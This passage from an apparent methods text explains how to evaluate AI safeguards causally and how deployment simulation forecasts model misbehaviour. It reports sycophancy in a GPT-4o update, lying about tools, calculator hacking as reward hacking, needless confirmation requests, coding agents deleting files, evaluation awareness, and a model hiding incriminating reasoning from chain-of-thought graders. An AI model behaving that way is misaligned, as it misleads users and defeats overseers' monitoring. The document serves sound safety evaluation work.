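Mulder and colleagues list three assumptions that connect the data to the causal question. One of them, consistency, requires the response to be one well-defined action. If the developer rewrote the crisis message halfway through the month, the 3% risk among at-risk users who saw it is an average over two messages and may be wrong for both. Folk and Dunn's study has the same problem if the chatbots changed during the year.

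Exchangeability requires that, among users with the same recorded risk and history, those who saw the message and those who did not would have had the same rate of harm under the same response. Positivity requires every kind of user to have some chance of seeing the message and some chance of not seeing it.

Exchangeability fails if the record of risk leaves out something that affects both whether a user sees the message and whether they come to harm. Suppose some at-risk users are in acute danger, but the evaluator has recorded only "at risk". Without a message, users in acute danger have a 10% risk of harm and the others 2%. The logs still show 24 harms among the 800 at-risk users who saw the message and 10 among the 200 who did not. At least three situations fit those counts.

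| What nobody recorded | Harm per 100,000 if everyone gets the message | Harm per 100,000 if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Acute users are as likely as others to see the message | 39.9 | 59.9 |
| Acute users are less likely to see it, and it has no effect | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Acute users are more likely to see it, and it halves their risk and that of the others | 38.9 | 67.9 |

In the second situation, 175 of the users at risk are acute. Of these, 100 see the message (57%), compared with 700 of the other 825 (85%), perhaps because people with a definite plan are careful about what they write. The users who don't see the message are therefore in more danger to begin with, so a useless message appears to prevent 20 cases of harm. In the third situation, 475 are acute, and 84% of them see the message, compared with 76% of the others. Here the message does prevent 29 cases, but weighting by the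 recorded risk still gives 20, so the weighted analysis can't be used to distinguish these situations.

The evaluator can work out how large the hidden difference would have to be to change her conclusion, and check whether a difference that large is realistic. To account for the whole benefit in this example, acute users would need five times the risk of the others and a much lower chance of seeing the message. She could also take a sample of at-risk conversations with and without a message, hide the message and everything after it, and ask clinicians to rate how acute each user's danger was. If the ratings were similar in both groups, the second situation would be less likely.

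An AI developer can sometimes do better than a hospital here, because software determines who sees the message. If that depends only on a classifier's score and the developer logs the score, an evaluator can compare users with the same score, among whom acute danger cannot affect who sees the message. But if the system shows the message to everyone above a fixed threshold and to nobody below it, positivity fails. No two users with the same score receive different responses, so weighting cannot provide a comparison. The comparison becomes possible only if something unrelated to the users' risk, such as a brief outage, sometimes keeps the message from people whose scores would have triggered it.

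## Testing the direction of influence by experiment

A developer can test what a crisis message does without waiting for an outage. If software tosses a coin for each user at risk and shows the message only on heads, nothing about the user can affect whether she sees it.

### What randomisation removes and what it leaves

Randomisation assigns responses by chance, which removes every arrow in the causal diagram from the user's condition to the response. Apart from chance differences, both groups then contain the same proportions of people in acute danger and of people who live alone. The evaluator doesn't have to record these characteristics or even think of them, whereas weighting corrects only for what she recorded.

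Randomisation also deals with reverse causation. Some users will have taken an overdose before the coin toss, but they are as likely to see the message as not. The message can't prevent an injury that has already happened, so these cases make it look less effective than it is, but not harmful.

Chance differences between the groups can still mislead. Suppose the developer randomly assigns 1,000 at-risk users to two groups of 500, and the true rate of harm is 5% without the message and 3% with it. The expected counts are 25 and 15, and an experiment of this size would detect a statistically significant difference only a little more than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting one, which is the usual target, the developer needs about 1,500 users in each group.

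Other problems start after the coin toss. If the message annoys some users and they leave for another chatbot, the developer won't learn of their injuries. If users who call the helpline become more visible to doctors, their injuries are more likely to be recorded. Comparing only the users who clicked the helpline link with everyone who saw no message also undoes the randomisation, because users decide whether to click. The main analysis should therefore compare everyone assigned to see the message with everyone assigned not to see it.

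One case's assignment can also affect another case. When staff spend time approving deletions for restricted coding agents, they have less time to watch the unrestricted ones. The unrestricted group then does worse than it would if no agent were restricted, so the restriction looks more effective than it is.

### Four ways to keep a comparison

A developer can randomize how the model behaves, who is exempt from a response to the monitor's scores, or who receives that response first. A developer can also skip randomization and record the scores without anyone acting on them.

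| Design | What it estimates | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of model behaviour | Effect of one behaviour compared with another | Some users get the worse version |
| Silent monitor | Risk at each score without the monitor's response | Nobody gets the response, and its effect remains unknown |
| Random hold-out group | Risk without the response, and the response's effect | The held-out cases lose protection |
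| Staggered rollout in random order | Effect of the response while some groups wait | Later groups wait, and the comparison ends when everyone has the response |

Randomly assigning a model's behaviour works well for choosing between two versions that both seem acceptable, such as two wordings of a crisis message that give the same helpline number. The comparison shows which wording leads to less harm, but not what would happen without any message.

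A silent monitor is easiest to justify before launch, when no one yet relies on it. If agents that score 30% go on to delete files 30% of the time, the score is a good estimate of the risk under the other safeguards. Silence is harder to justify when an agent scores 95%, so a developer may sensibly decide in advance that the monitor will report any score above 80%. There will then be no record of what those agents would have done if the monitor had stayed silent.

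A hold-out group can show whether restricting an agent helps, which running a monitor silently cannot. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, describe a hold-out set as a group of patients whose doctors don't receive the risk scores. The doctors still use their own judgement, and the patients can have any treatment available to other patients. When the score needs updating, analysts retrain it only on the hold-out set, so it continues to estimate the risk under ordinary care.

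Leaving a random group of agents unrestricted would have prevented the loop in which refitting the monitor switched off the safeguard. If a random 100 of the 1,000 agents in that example stay unrestricted, about 30 will delete files, and a monitor refitted to those 100 will still predict a risk of about 30%. The risk among the 900 restricted agents is about 15%, so the developer also learns that the restriction roughly halves the risk.

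The hold-out leads to 15 extra incidents among the 100. The table shows how the number of extra incidents and the precision change with the size of the hold-out, assuming exactly 30% of it has an incident.

| Hold-out size | Extra incidents | 95% interval for the unrestricted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 | 17% to 43% |
| 100 | 15 | 21% to 39% |
| 500 | 75 | 26% to 34% |

In this example, a hold-out of 50 leaves some doubt about whether these agents are above the 20% threshold for a restriction, and a hold-out of 100 is just large enough. Increasing it to 500 would lead to another 60 incidents without changing the decision.

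In a stepped-wedge trial, groups start receiving the response one after another, in random order, until all of them have it. Chislett and colleagues cite one in Wales that measured what happened to patients and health services when general practices began using a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions.

Suppose three groups of agents get the approval step one month apart, while the risk without approval falls from 30% to 12% because customers are learning to give their agents narrower permissions. In any given month, the risk with approval is half the risk without it.

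| Month | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 12%, with approval | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 9%, with approval | 9%, with approval | 18% |
| 4 | 6%, with approval | 6%, with approval | 6%, with approval |

Comparing month 1 with month 4 suggests that approval cut the risk by 80%. Comparing groups within month 2 or month 3 gives the correct answer, 50%. Month 4 adds no comparison because no group is still waiting. The developer drew the order by lot; starting with the customers who had the most trouble would have brought back confounding by indication.

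### When a rollout date can serve as an instrument

Customers often decide for themselves whether to use a new safeguard. Suppose a developer randomly chooses which customers can switch on the approval step from 1 March and which must wait until 1 April. In March, 60% of the first group switch it on. These are probably the customers whose agents have already caused trouble, so comparing them with the other 40% would be misleading.

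The rollout date can serve as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects who gets a response but has no other connection with the outcome. In March, 21% of the first group have an incident, compared with 30% of the waiting group. If the date matters only through the approval step, the whole difference of 9 percentage points comes from the 60% of the first group who switched it on. Dividing 9 by 0.6 gives an estimated reduction of 15 percentage points among those customers. The estimate does not apply to customers who decline the approval step when offered it.

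Three conditions must hold. First, the date must change how many customers use approval, which is easy to check. Second, it must share no cause with incidents. The lottery guarantees this, but the condition fails if the developer brings a launch forward because of an incident. Third, the date must affect incidents only through approval. This condition, called the exclusion restriction, is usually the one that fails, because releases rarely contain a single change.

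According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small adjustments to ChatGPT's training process separately and then combines them into one updated model. An update in April 2025 included changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. An evaluator who used that release date as an instrument for one of the changes would attribute the combined effects of all the changes to that one.

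The division makes the error larger. Suppose the 1 March release also includes a retrained model that lowers every customer's risk by 6 points. The first group's incident rate is then 15% instead of 21%, and the estimated effect of approval is 15 points divided by 0.6, or 25 points. The 6-point error has grown to 10 points, and it would have grown to 30 if only 20% of customers had switched approval on. An evaluator using a rollout date should therefore ask for the full list of what changed that day, including emails to customers and new advice from support staff.

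### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test of whether predictions change the outcomes they predict (outcome performativity, a form of performative prediction). It works in three steps:

1. Ignore what is known about each case, and give it a prediction of 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin.
2. Let people respond to the prediction as they normally would, and record whether the outcome happens.
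3. Compare the outcome rates in the two groups with a standard significance test, such as the chi-squared test.

The experiment has to assign risk labels at random because a useful monitor sorts agents by risk. The agents it labels dangerous will have more incidents than the rest even if nobody reads the labels. When the labels are random, the two groups contain the same kinds of agent, so a difference in incidents must come from the labels or from chance. In a test with coding agents, staff would receive a random "high risk" or "low risk" label for each agent and decide as usual what to restrict. Staff couldn't be told that the labels were random, because they would then ignore them.

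Gower-Winter and Krempl also estimate how many cases the test requires. If α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates after predictions of 0 and 1, the number in each group is:

N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Here χ² is the value the test statistic must reach, 3.841 at the usual 5% significance level. For outcome rates of 2% and 1%, the sum is 0.03 and the difference is 0.01, so the numerator is 0.06 − 0.0009 = 0.0591 and the denominator is 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002. The fraction is 295.5, and multiplying it by 3.841 gives about 1,135 cases per group.

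An experiment planned with 1,135 cases per group would be too small. That is the N at which the average counts, here about 23 outcomes in one group and 11 in the other, give a test statistic that just reaches the threshold of 3.841. Actual counts vary around these averages, so an evaluator with that many cases has roughly a 50% chance of falling short of the threshold and missing a real effect of this size.

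A conventional calculation adds a margin for this variation. For an 80% chance of detection, it replaces 3.841 (1.96 squared) with (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, which raises the required number to about 2,315 per group. Doubling the formula's result is generally a good approximation.

| Outcome rates | Cases per group, formula | Cases per group, 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 15% | 60 | 118 |
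| 5% and 3% | 740 | 1,500 |
| 2% and 1% | 1,135 | 2,315 |
| 0.02% and 0.01% | 115,000 | 235,000 |

The last row applies to many serious harms. If a harm is rare enough, an experiment with a few thousand users won't detect even a doubling of the risk. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects that can't be reliably detected with a given number of cases. They suggest that where effects are subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, deploying a predictive model may be inappropriate unless another method can detect the effects.

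The paper's one test on real data shows that small effects take a lot of data to detect. A Japanese fashion website had placed recommended clothes at random on the page, and the test treated the left or right position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position had a significant effect on clicks for men's clothing but not for women's. In random samples of 100,000 from the men's data, the test detected the effect only 52% of the time.

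The test also assumes that predictions affect all cases in the same way. If a "high risk" label makes careful customers' agents safer but provokes careless customers into bypassing the controls, the two effects can cancel out and produce a null result. Delayed outcomes are also a problem, because the evaluator must either wait for all of them or analyse only the cases that have finished.

Random labels are also much riskier than a hold-out when a monitor is already in use. Half of the dangerous agents get a "low risk" label, which may reassure staff, whereas staff who see no score will still rely on their own judgement. The test makes more sense while a developer is still collecting data to build the monitor, which is the stage Gower-Winter and Krempl intend it for.

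### Two randomised trials of chatbots

It is hard to separate the effect of chatbots on loneliness from the tendency of lonely people to use them by surveying users. Two trials randomly assigned participants to activities, but both also report associations with what participants chose or felt. These associations need to be considered separately because those choices and feelings were not randomized.

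Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of interacting (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

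Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to be lonelier, have less contact with other people and depend on it more emotionally, although the associations were small. They chose how far to exceed five minutes a day, so this comparison is observational even though it comes from a randomised trial. People who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk for longer.

Adjusting for time spent would not fix the comparison between conditions and could bias it. Suppose an engaging voice keeps people talking. Among participants who talk for half an hour a day, some in the voice group do so because the voice is pleasant, while those in the text group are more likely to have another reason, such as loneliness. At the same level of use, the voice group would then look less lonely than the text group, even if the voice had no effect on loneliness.

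Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) came closer to that comparison. It assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The analysis covered only the 155 people who finished, 78 in the chatbot group and 77 in the word-game group.

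The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a scale covering friendships, belonging and similar matters) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5), but not at the end. Four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued after the trial, compared with 62% of the word-game players. This doesn't suggest that ten minutes a day with Replika is especially habit-forming.

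Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on another result. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good ones. They present this as a mechanism in which a wish for connection leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which increases its social impact. But the trial did not assign anyone to see Replika as humanlike. The surveys measured this view and the reported impact at the same times, so people who felt that the chatbot had helped them may have come to see it as more humanlike.

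The word-game group's results are another reason for caution. Participants who attributed more humanlike qualities to the games also reported a greater social impact, with a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.30 for the chatbot. A word game is unlikely to change someone's friendships by seeming human, so part of the link may reflect a general habit of giving high ratings. However, the first link, between wanting connection and seeing the partner as humanlike, appeared only in the chatbot group.

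| Trial | Randomised comparison | Association that participants' choices or feelings could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | No significant effect of voice, text or topic | More use went with worse outcomes |
| Guingrich and Graziano | No significant difference in loneliness or social health between chatbot and word games | Seeing the chatbot as humanlike went with greater reported impact |

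With 155 people, the second trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation, so its null result does not rule out a moderate benefit or harm. A trial reported by UBC News, which found a chatbot no better than journaling, is more informative on this point because it had a third group. Among its 296 first-semester students, those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student each day became less lonely, so a two-week trial using that measure of loneliness could detect at least one real effect.

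Together, the trials make it unlikely that a few weeks of brief daily chatbot use has a large effect on loneliness. They can't show what happens to people who seek out a companion chatbot and talk to it for hours a day over many months. To test the effect of the amount of use, a developer could offer a daily limit to a random half of heavy users. The offer would be an instrument for time spent, and it would be more likely than a release date to satisfy the exclusion restriction because it changes little besides time spent.

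### A test that measured approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Such tests normally assign users at random. According to OpenAI, its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results seemed to show that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it decided to release the update because of the positive signals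 from users.

The update may well have caused people to give better ratings, and nothing in this account suggests that the influence ran the other way. But agreeing with users is one way to earn good ratings, so the sycophancy that made the model unsafe could also have improved its results on this test. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that OpenAI used to train the model, so a rating that had helped shape the model was then part of the evidence for releasing it.

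The length of the test matters too. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may like being told to quit her job tonight, give the response a thumbs-up, and regret quitting a month later. The test would record her thumbs-up immediately but would probably never record her regret.

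The same experiment could have used a better outcome measure. Reviewers could have taken random conversations from both groups, hidden which version had produced each reply, and counted how often the model endorsed a false belief or a rash plan. Sycophantic replies are much more common than injuries, so a small test might have detected the change. But the evaluator has to think of the right outcome before the release. Here the expert testers' unease was a clue that the existing measures were missing something, and OpenAI has since said that it will block launches based on such qualitative evidence even when A/B results look good.

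### The objection to withholding a response

An experiment on the crisis message itself would do serious harm, because it would withhold the message from some users at risk. With 1,500 such users in each group, 75 of those who saw no message would come to harm, compared with 45 if they had seen it. The developer would learn that the message works, but about 30 more people would be injured.

Medical researchers usually justify randomisation by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues point out that this justification mostly doesn't apply to a hold-out group. If acting on the scores is known to help, there is no equipoise, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to use the scores. Equipoise can exist when a model is first introduced, before anyone has established its value, which makes that the best time for a randomised comparison.

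They argue for hold-outs after that point because an inaccurate score harms everybody. Without a hold-out, a developer must either keep an ageing model or update it naively and accept the resulting underestimates. All three options harm someone, and the harm from a bad score can continue for as long as people use it.

The strength of this argument depends on the outcome. Chislett and colleagues accept that a hold-out could be justified for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admission over the following year. Family doctors consider its scores alongside many other factors, and a missing score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. For the Epic sepsis model, they reject a hold-out even with consent, because a missed alert could be fatal within hours and a patient in intensive care is too ill to agree to the risk.

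The sepsis example assumes that the alerts help. Kamran and colleagues found that one version of that model did no better than chance before doctors suspected sepsis themselves, so patients without alerts might have lost little. A hospital couldn't have known this without a test. It could have tested the model by running it silently before launch, without taking an existing safeguard away from anyone.

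Requiring consent can also make the hold-out group unrepresentative. Chislett and colleagues expect volunteers to differ from other patients, so a model retrained on them would be less accurate for everyone else. Similarly, if a developer asked customers to volunteer their coding agents for a hold-out, those with good backups and narrow permissions would be the most willing. If the risk without the restriction were 18% for these volunteers but averaged 30% across all customers, the developer might conclude from the volunteers that no customer needed the restriction.

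Chislett and colleagues also consider selecting whole clusters, such as hospitals or regions, at random. Everyone in a cluster then gets the same care, but a few unusual clusters can bias the result. For a developer, a cluster might be a corporate customer with many agents, and that customer would at least not have to work under two sets of rules.

The argument for hold-outs in hospitals rests largely on the difficulty of modelling the effect of doctors' responses, because health records rarely show which treatments were given because of a score. This difficulty is smaller for an AI developer, which can log every automatic restriction and the score that triggered it. But if the developer restricts every agent that scores above a fixed threshold of 20%, it still has no comparison group. It can create one by randomly choosing which agents to restrict among those that score close to 20%. The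 decision is least certain for these agents, so a wrong assignment does the least harm. The result measures the restriction's effect near the threshold and may not hold for an agent that scores 60%.

For the coding agents, a small random hold-out seems defensible if the developer tells customers about it, keeps backups so that deletions can be reversed, and sets a rule in advance for stopping early. Letting customers refuse will bias the group somewhat, but the developer can compare the scores of those who refuse and those who stay. None of these protections would make an injury reversible, so for users at risk of suicide, the developer should keep the crisis message on and randomise only between versions that it has good reason to think are equally safe.

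## Forecasting misbehaviour before release and checking it afterwards

Before release, a model has no users for an experiment on a safeguard, but the developer can record how often it expects the model to misbehave and later count how often it does. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this on several of OpenAI's own models. Their method, deployment simulation, gives each new model the conversations that users had held with an older one.

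### From old conversations to a checked forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Take recent conversations with the model now in use, pick user messages at random, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
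4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each kind (here an AI model with written instructions), and record the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast.
5. If the developer releases the model, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

Because the openings are a random sample, ordinary requests appear about as often as in real use. Most safety tests use prompts written or chosen for their difficulty, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often users will encounter failures.

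The simulation stops after one reply, so it misses how the new model affects the rest of the conversation. If a more flattering model leads users to confide more, openings from old conversations won't show this. Williams and colleagues report no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments.

The fifth step also cannot detect consistent errors by the grader, because it compares the grader's flags before release with the same grader's flags afterwards. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies both times, the forecast can look perfect. To detect misaligned behaviour such as deception, the graders read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, so they depend on that reasoning to reveal the misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that later model is less likely than its predecessor to put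 incriminating information in its chain of thought.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The sample came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 categories, of which eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine covered misaligned behaviour and awareness of being tested.

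### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models fail. The other used the previous model's rate of each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast for the new model.

Simulation was better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the difficult prompts got it right in 7 (54%). The 13 cases are pooled over three releases. The forum announcement of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the percentages to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the cases come from GPT-5.4.

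Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were also ties, all on extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so that test predicted no change each time. This is a real weakness, but it affects only one category. Without extremism, simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. Without extremism, the two are almost level, at 17 and 16 out of 24.

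OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecasts the actual rates of misbehaviour with a median error of a factor of 1.5, such as forecasting 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91. Almost any sensible forecast will correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

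The formal comparison also gave no support to the claim that simulation forecasts better than simply repeating the previous rate. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the comparison, filing the hypothesis and the test publicly before looking at the results. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. Simulation did better than the previous rate in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and a few large hits and misses decided the result.

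| Category, flags per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

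In the first row, the rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. In the last three rows, the forecast would have misled a developer, because it predicted a decrease from the old rate when the observed rate increased.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation had a smaller error than repeating the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes. However, repeating the old rate is bound to fail when the rate changes a lot, and nobody can tell before release which categories will change that much.

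### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is a small deception that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the score was meant to reward. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period, and their automated search would have found it before GPT-5.1's release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the search found in retrospect.

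The forecast for GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low. To find out why, the team compared three rates. The first was the original forecast, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from GPT-5.2's conversations. The second came from another simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own conversations after release. The third was the rate observed in real use. A gap between the two simulations comes from a change in what users bring to the model, because only the openings differ. The second simulation and real use share the same traffic, so a gap between them comes from the test environment not matching real conditions.

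The two errors multiply and can cancel. Suppose the forecast and the observed rate are both 10 per 100,000, but the second simulation gives 20. Using the old openings halved the forecast and the simulated environment doubled it, so it matched the observed rate only by chance.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the environment generated replies with different software from the real product, and say they have since fixed this.

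Tool use is harder to reproduce, because a tool's response can depend on web pages and files that have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased agent also can't safely repeat the old task on live systems, because it might cause the damage being forecast. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the team had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. In one setup, the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. When the simulator had these resources, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them. A judge guessing at random would be wrong 50% of the time. But the simulator was also GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might still see a difference.

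The method still can't measure rare harms, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to work for anything less frequent than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing at all in a simulation of a million conversations.

### Was it really a forecast?

A forecast can be prospective in two senses. It may come before the model's release, or only before the forecasters see the results. The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table above are prospective only in the second sense.

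Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the release. But they began counting on 12 March, seven days after deployment, which would put the release on 5 March. Time zones may explain the difference. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. Afterwards they found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured their own method. One was an error in the estimates from the difficult prompts. The other was a typo in the rate of fabricated facts under GPT-5.2, which they had entered as 74 instead of 267.7.

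The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable if simulation had no advantage.

| Forecasts | Against the previous rate | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First set, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised set, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first set could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and it shows no significant advantage over either alternative. The improved simulation may well be better, and the team couldn't tune it directly to the outcomes, which were kept hidden. But by 20 April the public had been using GPT-5.4 for six weeks, and people at the company may have heard about the model despite the rule against looking at the validation data. Williams and colleagues say that the final 0.047 is not confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

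The simulations for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective. They are a fair test of whether the method can work, but a weaker test of whether a developer would have forecast misbehaviour accurately at the time.

### When the instructions change during a deployment

A forecast also assumes that the product stays the same after release. The typical category's rate varied more from week to week within a single deployment than from one model to the next, although the reverse was true for the most changeable categories. Taken at face value, this suggests using only the most recent conversations as openings. Williams and colleagues used a longer period and now think recent data might have been better.

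They add that system-prompt updates and other adjustments confound this comparison. A developer can change the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, at any time without releasing a new model. Suppose the graders flag 60 replies per 100,000 in the second week after release and 30 in the third. Users may have moved on to safer topics, or the developer may have added a sentence to the system prompt. If the developer did so because of the second week's flags, the misbehaviour led to its own decline. Newer openings would improve the next forecast if users had changed topics, but if the system prompt had changed, they wouldn't help unless the simulation also used the new prompt.

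If a change log records the old and new wording, an evaluator can separate the two by replaying both weeks' openings under both prompts. Here are invented results in which the prompt is responsible:

| Openings from | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Second week | 60 | 30 |
| Third week | 60 | 30 |

If the users had changed instead, the difference would appear between the rows. Without such a log, a forecast of 60 followed by an observed 30 could be judged wrong even though it was correct for the product before it changed.

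### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A test can also change the behaviour it measures. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Deployment simulation should reduce this problem because the conversation openings come from real users.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways and compared real conversations with a mix of standard alignment, coding and mathematics tests.

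| Measure | Real conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that its alignment is under test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how it is graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

In the simulation, the separate copy labelled 5.1% of conversations as tests, and all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The standard tests were easy to spot, often just from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file with a telltale name. Many of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests came from ChatGPT users giving it homework or informally testing its abilities.

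Even when the averages are similar, the model could be unusually suspicious in the conversations where it misbehaves, which are a tiny fraction of the total if the rate is 10 per 100,000. A reader of the forum announcement asked about this, and someone replied that tool errors and other unexpected events tend to prompt such suspicions in both real use and simulations. Measures that rely on the model's written reasoning also miss any awareness the model doesn't put in writing.

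The result may not hold for newer models either. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. A developer would have to repeat the comparison for each new model. This can be done before release, because the comparison needs only the simulated replies and a sample of real ones.

### The forecasts that nobody checks

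The fifth step is possible only if the developer releases the model, because otherwise there is no real use to measure. OpenAI says it has already used results from deployment simulation to inform mitigations and deployment decisions. Forecasts are meant to inform such decisions, but a forecast that does so also helps determine whether anyone will ever check it.

After an alarming forecast, the developer may fix the model before releasing it. The observed rate is then for a different version. If that rate is low, the forecast will look like a false alarm even if it was correct for the original version, which is another case of the treatment paradox. If the developer withholds the model instead, there is no observed rate.

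An invented example shows how basing release decisions on forecasts affects a forecaster's record. Over the years, a developer has 90 candidate models. Half would misbehave 20 times per 100,000 replies, and the other half 40 times. Each forecast is equally likely to be half the true rate, equal to it or double it. The developer releases only the models with forecasts below 30 per 100,000.

| True rate | Forecast | Candidates | Decision |
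|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 15 | Release |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | Release |
| 20 | 40 | 15 | Withhold |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | Release |
| 40 | 40 | 15 | Withhold |
| 40 | 80 | 15 | Withhold |

Among the 45 released models, the observed rate is twice the forecast in 30 cases and equal to it in 15. The method's errors are balanced over all 90 candidates, but anyone who saw only the released models would conclude that it underestimates misbehaviour. If the developer doubled every forecast to correct for this apparent bias, it would release only 15 of the 90. The record of released models also omits 15 false alarms, which are the withheld models whose true rate was 20.

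Williams and colleagues' record is less affected by this than future ones will be. They made the retrospective forecasts, and the final ones for GPT-5.4, after release, so these could not have prevented any model's release. But every model in the study had already passed OpenAI's other safety tests, so the study can't show how accurate the method is for a model dangerous enough to fail them. As developers give simulation more weight in release decisions, the published records will become more selective.

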